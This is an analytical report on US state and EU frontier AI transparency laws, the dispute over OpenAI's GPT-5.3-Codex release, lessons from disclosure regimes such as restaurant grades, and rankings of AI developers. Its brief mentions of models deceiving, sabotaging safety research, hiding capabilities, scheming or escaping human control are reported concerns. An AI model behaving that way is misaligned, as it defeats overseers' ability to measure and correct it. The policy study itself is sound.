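The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works. Each year the developer pays an outside firm with relevant technical expertise to audit it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying them or taking them off its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses its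 internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which could help anyone comparing developers.

The European Union relies more on a regulator than on the public. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

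The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Published | Confidential | Verified by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework; transparency report with each frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; redacted material | No required outside check; the attorney general can sue |
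| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Framework; transparency reports; state's list of registered large developers | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; redacted material | No required outside check; a state office can add reporting rules and the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315, registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Framework; transparency reports; audit summary and redacted audit report | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; auditors' working papers held by the state | Independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue |
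| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Full framework and model reports; serious-incident reports | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases under the Code |

California's law therefore makes more documents public than the EU rules guarantee, but EU officials have more power than California's to check whether the documents are accurate.

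### The threat of federal pre-emption

All three state laws could lose force if Congress or a court decided that federal law overrides them. As of early December 2026, neither has done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarises a year of attempts to override state AI laws, none of which produced a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws.

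In its legislative blueprint of March 2026, the administration said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which will absorb the work of the earlier task force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

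Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would federalise the three states' frontier safety laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

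That changed after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Trahan now proposes a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. If Congress passes a floor, someone will have to decide which laws are stronger, including whether a 72-hour deadline for a narrow class of incidents is stronger than a 15-day deadline for a wide one.

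### Each developer writes its own standard

The American laws center on rules that each company writes for itself and must then follow. SB 53 makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is an improvement because a company could otherwise quietly ignore its safety policy. But a company that promises more also has more ways to break the law.

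Suppose two companies, Harrow and Finch, release equally capable models after doing the same internal tests. Harrow promised in its framework that an outside team would attack every new model for three weeks before release, but the team got only two. Finch wrote in its framework that it "considers external testing where appropriate". It considered external testing for this model and decided against it. Finch complied with its framework, while Harrow broke its own and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, even though it tested its model more thoroughly.

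A sensible lawyer at Harrow would suggest changing "three weeks" to "an appropriate period", which would be harder to violate but would tell readers less. If other companies' lawyers gave the same advice, frameworks would converge on promises that careful and careless developers could both keep, much like the document in the signalling example that costs every company 2 to publish. The risk of public embarrassment discourages such changes, since a company has to publish and justify a material change, and customers or employees may object to a weaker promise. How well this works depends on how closely people read the changes.

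A developer can reduce its legal exposure without publicly lowering its ambitions by keeping a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic does. OpenAI also separates its voluntary Preparedness Framework from its compliance framework. This separation has an honest purpose, since it lets a company describe goals it isn't certain of meeting without risking a lawsuit each time it falls short. But it also leaves readers unsure which promises the state can enforce.

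SB 53 doesn't fully settle whether a company's voluntary policy counts as its frontier AI framework. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a detailed voluntary policy could fit that description whatever its title. A company could argue that its framework is the document it published to satisfy the statute. Even if a court agreed, a false claim to have followed the voluntary policy might still break the law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

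Pledges to pause are the hardest promises to keep, because a company gives up the most by pausing when it has a powerful model and rivals close behind. Four companies weakened such pledges in 2026, including Anthropic, which gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, not legal exposure, and nothing in the public record shows that SB 53 caused the change.

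But SB 53 wouldn't have prevented it either, even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework. A company can replace a firm promise with a vague one as long as it publishes a justification, which nobody has to approve. The text also appears to let a company change its framework, release a model under the new terms the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

### The first test case: GPT-5.3-Codex

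The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, and it depended on the wording of the company's own framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm, especially if people automated its use or ran it at scale.

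The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with high cyber risk, in case the model acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its capabilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

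OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

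Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, there was still the question of how autonomous the model was. OpenAI relied on proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove that the new one lacked long-range autonomy.

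The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considered the rules clear. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

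California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public outcome had followed by early December 2026. The office may have looked into the matter and accepted OpenAI's reading, may still be investigating, or may never have opened a case.

On the published facts, OpenAI's position seems weaker on procedure than on substance. It could easily have rewritten the ambiguous sentence in its framework and published a justification. Instead, it explained its reading in a report on the model that the reading exempted. The law's good-faith exception would help OpenAI if the dispute were only about a misleading statement. But the clause on breaking one's own framework has no such exception, so the meaning of the ambiguous sentence could decide a case.

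The dispute also shows how much skill a reader needs to use these documents. The Midas Project had to find a safeguard in one document, notice its apparent absence in another and know enough about autonomy benchmarks to question the company's defence. It could do this only because OpenAI's framework tied specific safeguards to specific risk levels, whereas Finch's framework would have given it nothing to check.

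### Models below the threshold

Training compute has become a poor way to identify the most dangerous models, though it seemed convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing power had.

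SB 53 may still cover those models, because it counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier model. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for an original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold of 10^26. If the company then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, although no single stage reached 10^26.

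The definition is less clear about a small model trained on the outputs of a large one. The statute doesn't mention the computing used to produce training data, so a company could argue that only the small model's own training counts. A capable model might then stay under the threshold because the work that took the most computing isn't counted.

If Kaplan's figures count everything the statute counts, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not frontier models under California law. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold is enough. But the duties to publish a transparency report with a new model and to report incidents, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, apply only to frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming company with an equally capable model might not.

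The whistleblower provisions cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. The law could therefore protect an employee who warns the attorney general about a model even if the company had no duty to publish anything about it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers, because coverage depends on how much computing the developer used. Companies seldom reveal that figure, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. A reader who finds no transparency report for a new model may not know whether the developer broke the law or had no duty to publish one.

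New York and Illinois copied the 10^26 threshold, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced also covers only developers that train models above it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The EU's lower threshold would cover the invented model at 9 × 10^25, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. California's Department of Technology can't change the state's definitions itself, but by 1 January 2027 it must recommend whether to update them, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

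### Light rules and missing verification

The case for a light law is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Legislators would have struggled to choose good tests in 2025, and Kaplan's figures suggest that even the one technical number they chose was out of date within about a year. A law that lets companies write their own frameworks can accommodate safeguards that legislators hadn't thought of. California's lawmakers also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In the findings that open SB 53, they noted that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Requiring the developers that fell short to publish something was an achievable first step.

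Industry groups object more to having many laws than to the content of any one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general. It is therefore poor evidence about three similar statutes that apply to a handful of very large companies.

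The main weakness of SB 53 is that it relies on developers' own accounts and provides little means of verifying them. A large developer must describe its use of outside assessors and disclose how far they took part, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. The Office of Emergency Services receives the developer's own summaries, and SB 53 doesn't give it the power to test models or inspect company records. The attorney general can sue, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

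SB 53's definition of an incident has also drawn criticism, including from the law's author, Wiener. The law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI, and Wiener told Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*) that this was a mistake.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California can still fix part of this as it implements the law, and that its choices will have consequences elsewhere. New York's new office could require more detailed reports without a new statute.

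Illinois will add outside auditors, who will check only whether a company complied with the law, including whether it followed the framework it wrote. An auditor of Larkfield, the invented company with the virology quiz, could confirm that the company asked every question and scored the answers properly, and that the score was below the mark that would have required a filter. The auditor would not have to judge whether a multiple-choice quiz adequately tested the model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

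## What did disclosure rules achieve in other industries?

The AI disclosure laws are too new to have much of a record, but other industries have published information about safety and quality for decades. Researchers have checked whether restaurants got cleaner, patients lived longer and factories polluted less. In several cases the published numbers improved without good evidence that actual safety or quality had improved.

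### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year. They started from 100 and deducted points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. Under the new rule they also issued a card for the window, with an A for 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card with its score.

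*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions to study restaurant hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but much of the rise came from changes in the scoring rules. Dropping the inspectors' subjective overall rating in July 1997 added about 8 points by itself. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to the cards in cities that required restaurants to post them, and 3.3 points where posting was voluntary.

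Customers also responded to the cards. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1 percent at those with a C.

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and estimated that the cards had reduced them by 20 percent. The finding became one of the best known in disclosure research. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the result in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

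Ho and colleagues had believed the result themselves. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and King County, they found that hospital admissions there fluctuated too much for a trial to detect even a 20 percent effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

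The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. It affected Southern California much more than the north. Cases peaked around 1994 and were falling across the region well before the first grade card went up. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Jin and Leslie had missed the outbreak because their data began in 1995 and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues ran the same statistical model on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found an equally large "effect".

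The model also had a flaw of its own. Jin and Leslie used a second comparison, admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food, which hygiene grades shouldn't affect. Ho and colleagues worked through the arithmetic on a logarithmic scale, where a change of −0.19 is a fall of about 17 percent:

- Food-related admissions changed by −0.19 in Los Angeles and by −0.19 in the rest of Southern California, so grading made no visible difference.
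- Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region, which is again almost no difference.
- The original model allowed only one trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison region, so it averaged −0.19 and 0.09 into −0.05.
- Measured against −0.05, food-related admissions in Los Angeles seemed to have fallen by an extra 0.15 and other admissions to have risen by an extra 0.14. The model read the gap between them, about 0.28, as the benefit of grading.

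In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved matters in nearby counties, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The outbreak is the better explanation, because salmonella cases had been falling for about three years before the county voted for the cards.

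The grades may still have prevented illness. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues noted that a small number of outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a sound study would probably miss even a substantial benefit. They also didn't challenge the findings on scores and revenue, which still suggest that restaurants earned better scores and that diners favored those with an A, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill.

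Grades can also stop distinguishing one restaurant from another. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, all but eight had an A, and those eight had a B. Inspectors had given 703 restaurants a score of exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and only two a score of 89. One inspector had told a newspaper years earlier that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that he or she usually gave a warning instead.

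San Diego's underlying scores were still informative. A restaurant that scored 95 or more at one inspection had an 80 percent chance of doing so again at the next, compared with 47 percent for a restaurant that had scored lower. Diners who saw only the letter grade didn't get that information. New York's grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its score in the next, and Ho thought the city's complicated inspection criteria were a likely reason. New York's inspectors also had less time for the restaurants with the greatest health hazards, because the system required them to settle the grades of less risky ones.

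### Heart surgeons and their patients

New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital in December 1990, and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because raw death rates can rank surgeons incorrectly.

Suppose one surgeon loses 10 percent of very ill patients and 2 percent of healthier ones, while another loses 15 percent and 5 percent. The first is better with both groups. But if the first operates on 150 very ill patients and 50 healthier ones, 16 of the 200 die, or 8 percent. If the second operates on 20 very ill patients and 180 healthier ones, 12 die, or 6 percent. Risk adjustment corrects for the difference in patients by comparing each surgeon's results with those expected for the patients that surgeon treated.

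Risk adjustment can correct only for what the records contain. A database may show that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is, and a surgeon who has examined the patient can turn away someone who is more likely to die than the records suggest. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues gave two further reasons for surgeons to avoid very ill patients in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). Weaker surgeons may get nearly the same results as the best ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference in skill by treating mostly healthy patients. And even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths in a small sample can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

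Earlier studies had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply in New York, and concluded that the report cards had improved care. But they counted only patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, because a hospital can't easily choose who arrives with a heart attack. Their data covered about 1.8 million patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, and they compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere.

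After the report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery in those two states were healthier than before. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, a proxy for illness, fell by about 4 to 5 percent relative to other states. Surgeons did more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but all of the increase was among people who hadn't been in hospital the year before.

Outcomes worsened for the sicker patients, those who had a hospital stay in the year before their heart attack. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points and repeat heart attacks by about half a point. Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Yet among patients who had bypass surgery, the only group the earlier studies had examined, Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The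 published measure improved because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

The report cards did some good. More of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough proxy for high quality. Their data covered at most the first four years, and they noted that the long-run benefits could be large if weak surgeons stopped operating and others improved.

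AI developers choose their customers and uses, much as surgeons choose patients. A company whose models help security researchers find software flaws will probably see more dangerous requests than one whose models mostly write marketing copy, so raw counts of misuse would make the security company look worse. If the counts affected its reputation, the company could lower them by turning away legitimate researchers.

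Dranove and colleagues suggested reporting on everyone who has an illness rather than everyone who has an operation, which would leave less room for such selection. The closest equivalent for AI would be to report on every highly capable model a company trains, but California's transparency reports cover only the models a company decides to release.

### Toxic chemicals and reported reductions

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that made factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law doesn't limit releases, but total reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade.

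In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that companies whose share prices dropped most when the figures came out later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. This could mean that publicity caused part of the fall, but they measured the cuts with the inventory itself, and the law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

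In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reported emissions with readings from air-quality monitors. Large drops in reported emissions didn't always come with similar drops in the concentrations that the monitors recorded. They also checked the numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many natural sets of figures, where about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some of those figures were inaccurate.

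A factory could also drop out of the data without becoming much cleaner. For many chemicals, it had to report only if it used more than 10,000 pounds in a year. A factory that cut its use from 10,400 pounds to 9,900 could stop reporting, and a reader who treated the missing entry as zero would think the factory had eliminated its releases. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this threshold could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

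That figure applies to one state and one source of error, and nobody has a reliable national estimate of how much of the fall was real, though some of it surely was. A neighbour comparing two factories couldn't easily tell which had cut its pollution and which had changed its estimation method. AI developers could unintentionally cause the same confusion, for example if one changed its monitoring between two models and then reported fewer violations.

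### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors often rely on professional raters to learn how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. These raters have far more time than an ordinary reader and can study many of the same documents, yet they often disagree. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

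Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divided the disagreement between raters into scope, measurement and weighting. Scope is what a rater counts. One rater may include a company's political lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how a rater judges each item. Two raters may both include working conditions, but one assesses them by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from employees. Weighting is how much each item matters to the final score.

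Differences in how raters measured the same attributes accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, differences in which attributes they included for 38 percent, and differences in weighting for only 6 percent. Agreeing on what matters most would therefore have done little to reconcile the ratings. Raters also seemed to form overall impressions of companies, since a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others.

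Credit ratings agree much more closely, with a correlation above 0.9 between the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Both try to predict only whether a borrower will repay, and defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong. But the agencies can agree and still be wrong, as they were before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many of the same mortgage securities that later collapsed.

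People who rank AI developers face all three sources of disagreement, and they have no equivalent of a default to settle an argument about catastrophic risk.

### Complaints about illegal posts in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in January 2018, required large social media companies to remove illegal posts quickly. Companies that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. In the first reports, which covered the first half of 2018, Twitter counted about 265,000 complaints, YouTube about 215,000, and Facebook 886.

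Facebook's count was hundreds of times lower largely because it collected complaints differently. YouTube and Twitter put complaints under the new law in the ordinary menu for reporting a post. Facebook put them in a separate form that was harder to find, so most of its users reported posts through the ordinary menu, as breaches of Facebook's own rules. Facebook left those complaints out of its count.

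In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report on the complaints it received. The office objected that the complaint form was too hard to find and that the count left out complaints made through the more popular route. The first reports had come out about a year earlier, and anyone who had used them to compare the companies had been misled.

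The law specified what to report and when, and all three companies published a number under the same heading. The numbers weren't comparable because each company had designed its own process for producing them. People questioned Facebook's figure because it looked odd beside the other two. Fewer would have done so if Facebook had reported 90,000 complaints. A count of AI safety incidents would likewise depend on how easily staff and users could report them and on who decided which ones qualified.

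### When disclosure changes behaviour

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reviewed disclosure policies across many fields and argued that disclosure works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. Restaurant grades were their model case, because a diner sees the card at the door just before choosing where to eat. Ho pointed out that their evidence for grading all came from Los Angeles. The salmonella findings weaken their best example of a public benefit, but diners and restaurants did respond roughly as their theory predicts.

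Their account and the other cases suggest that disclosure works best when it uses a simple common measure, someone other than the company does the inspecting, readers can act on what they learn, and outcomes are frequent enough to show whether the measure tracks them.

Frontier AI has no simple common measure of catastrophic risk. The industry could adopt one, but San Diego's A grades for restaurants suggest that readers would learn nothing from a pass mark that every developer barely met. Publishing the detailed results alongside a summary would help, as Ho recommended for restaurants.

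Developers also mostly inspect themselves, like the chemical factories and unlike the restaurants. Outside inspection is the easiest of the missing conditions to meet, because it requires only money, access and qualified people. But it isn't enough if inspectors can't apply the criteria consistently, as New York's restaurant scores show.

Some readers of AI disclosures can act on them, but doing so protects them less than avoiding a dirty restaurant protects a diner. A person who avoids a careless developer's chatbot is still exposed if one of that developer's models helps someone else make a weapon.

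The hardest condition to meet is that outcomes be frequent. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 4 percent chance. After five years, the careful developer has a 95 percent chance of having caused no catastrophe, and the careless one has an 82 percent chance. Observers who initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless would, after five years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it was careful at only about 54 percent. Even with an average of 213 salmonella hospitalisations a year in Los Angeles in the late 1990s, researchers couldn't establish whether its restaurant grades had prevented any.

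Lesser harms from AI, such as fraud or small cyberattacks, are much more common than catastrophes, so disclosure about them could work more as it does for restaurants, with results that readers can check against experience. However, a developer that prevents small harms may not be good at preventing catastrophes. The safeguards overlap, but a filter that stops fraud is weak evidence about whether a model would try to escape human control.

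The comparison with restaurants and surgeons is weak in other ways. A statistician can compare thousands of restaurants, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each replaces its models several times a year. One developer's catastrophe could also harm everyone, whereas a bad surgeon doesn't endanger another surgeon's patients. In some respects, though, outsiders are better placed to judge AI developers. Researchers can test a released model themselves, while diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen. And because developers are so few, a small group of specialists can follow all of them.

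Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in the rarity and scale of its worst accidents. Kierans and colleagues reported that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how they manage risk, not only by whether they meet the minimum rules. These institutions have expertise and can demand documents, and they can raise a premium or refuse a loan before an accident happens.

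Good compliance records can mislead experts too. Kierans and colleagues cited research that found serious safety problems had persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. The researchers described a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An inspector who read only the operator's compliance records could have missed the problems.

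## Do rankings of AI developers agree, and what do they measure?

Few policymakers or customers will read one system card of more than 200 pages, let alone compare nine. Several research groups do this reading for them and score the developers. Two broad rankings mostly agree on which companies belong near the top but agree much less on the rest, and both depend heavily on what the companies chose to publish.

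### Counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. A company gets one point for each question it answers in enough detail. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company releases it, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to misuse.

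The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports answering the questions, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Two researchers then scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. They showed every company its draft scores. Companies corrected or added to about 19 answers each, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

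The average final score was just under 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14.

IBM's score shows that it is open about its models, not that it is careful with dangerous ones. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, so it faces few of the risks that frontier developers do. It earned its point for evaluating risks by publishing results from a test of harmful content, including a score of 0.86 for violence, where higher is better, but a score of 0.40 would have earned the same point. Larkfield, the invented company with the virology quiz, could have earned it too. A company also gets as much credit for publishing an organisation chart as for testing its model's risks before release.

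Only ten of the 100 questions deal directly with a model's risks and the measures taken in training to reduce them. On those ten, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 7 each, Google 3 and xAI 0. On all 100, Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. A reader who cares mainly about severe risks would therefore rank OpenAI above Google, reversing their published order.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, they stop disclosing once they reach the middle of the ranking, much as Birch stopped when another disclosure would have cost more than it earned.

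The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how much transparency declined, because 55 of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged and several had become stricter. Some of the decline was real. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the team that produced the scores, notes that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitment to release them.

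Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging about 54 points, compared with 25 for those that left the work to the researchers. More open companies may be more willing to write reports. But writing one also lets a company release facts that the researchers couldn't have found, so some of the gap probably comes from the method. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

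### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess how well companies manage risk, which takes much more judgement than counting disclosures. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

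Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert could base a governance grade mainly on a company's written whistleblowing policy and another on how the company had treated whistleblowers. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

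| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
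| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. The institute's table gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, but the accompanying text calls it a C+. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores is not meaningful.

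The three leaders all got a C+ for risk assessment. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic for testing whether models scheme and whether they can do AI research alone. But none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had gotten a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

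Reviewers graded companies on **current harms** using incidents, military work and safety benchmarks run by outside groups. They gave xAI a failing grade, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" people. Alibaba Cloud did better on the benchmarks than reviewers had expected.

Only five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. Reviewers considered Anthropic's the most detailed, but one thought the company's retreat from a unilateral pause had undermined frameworks across the industry.

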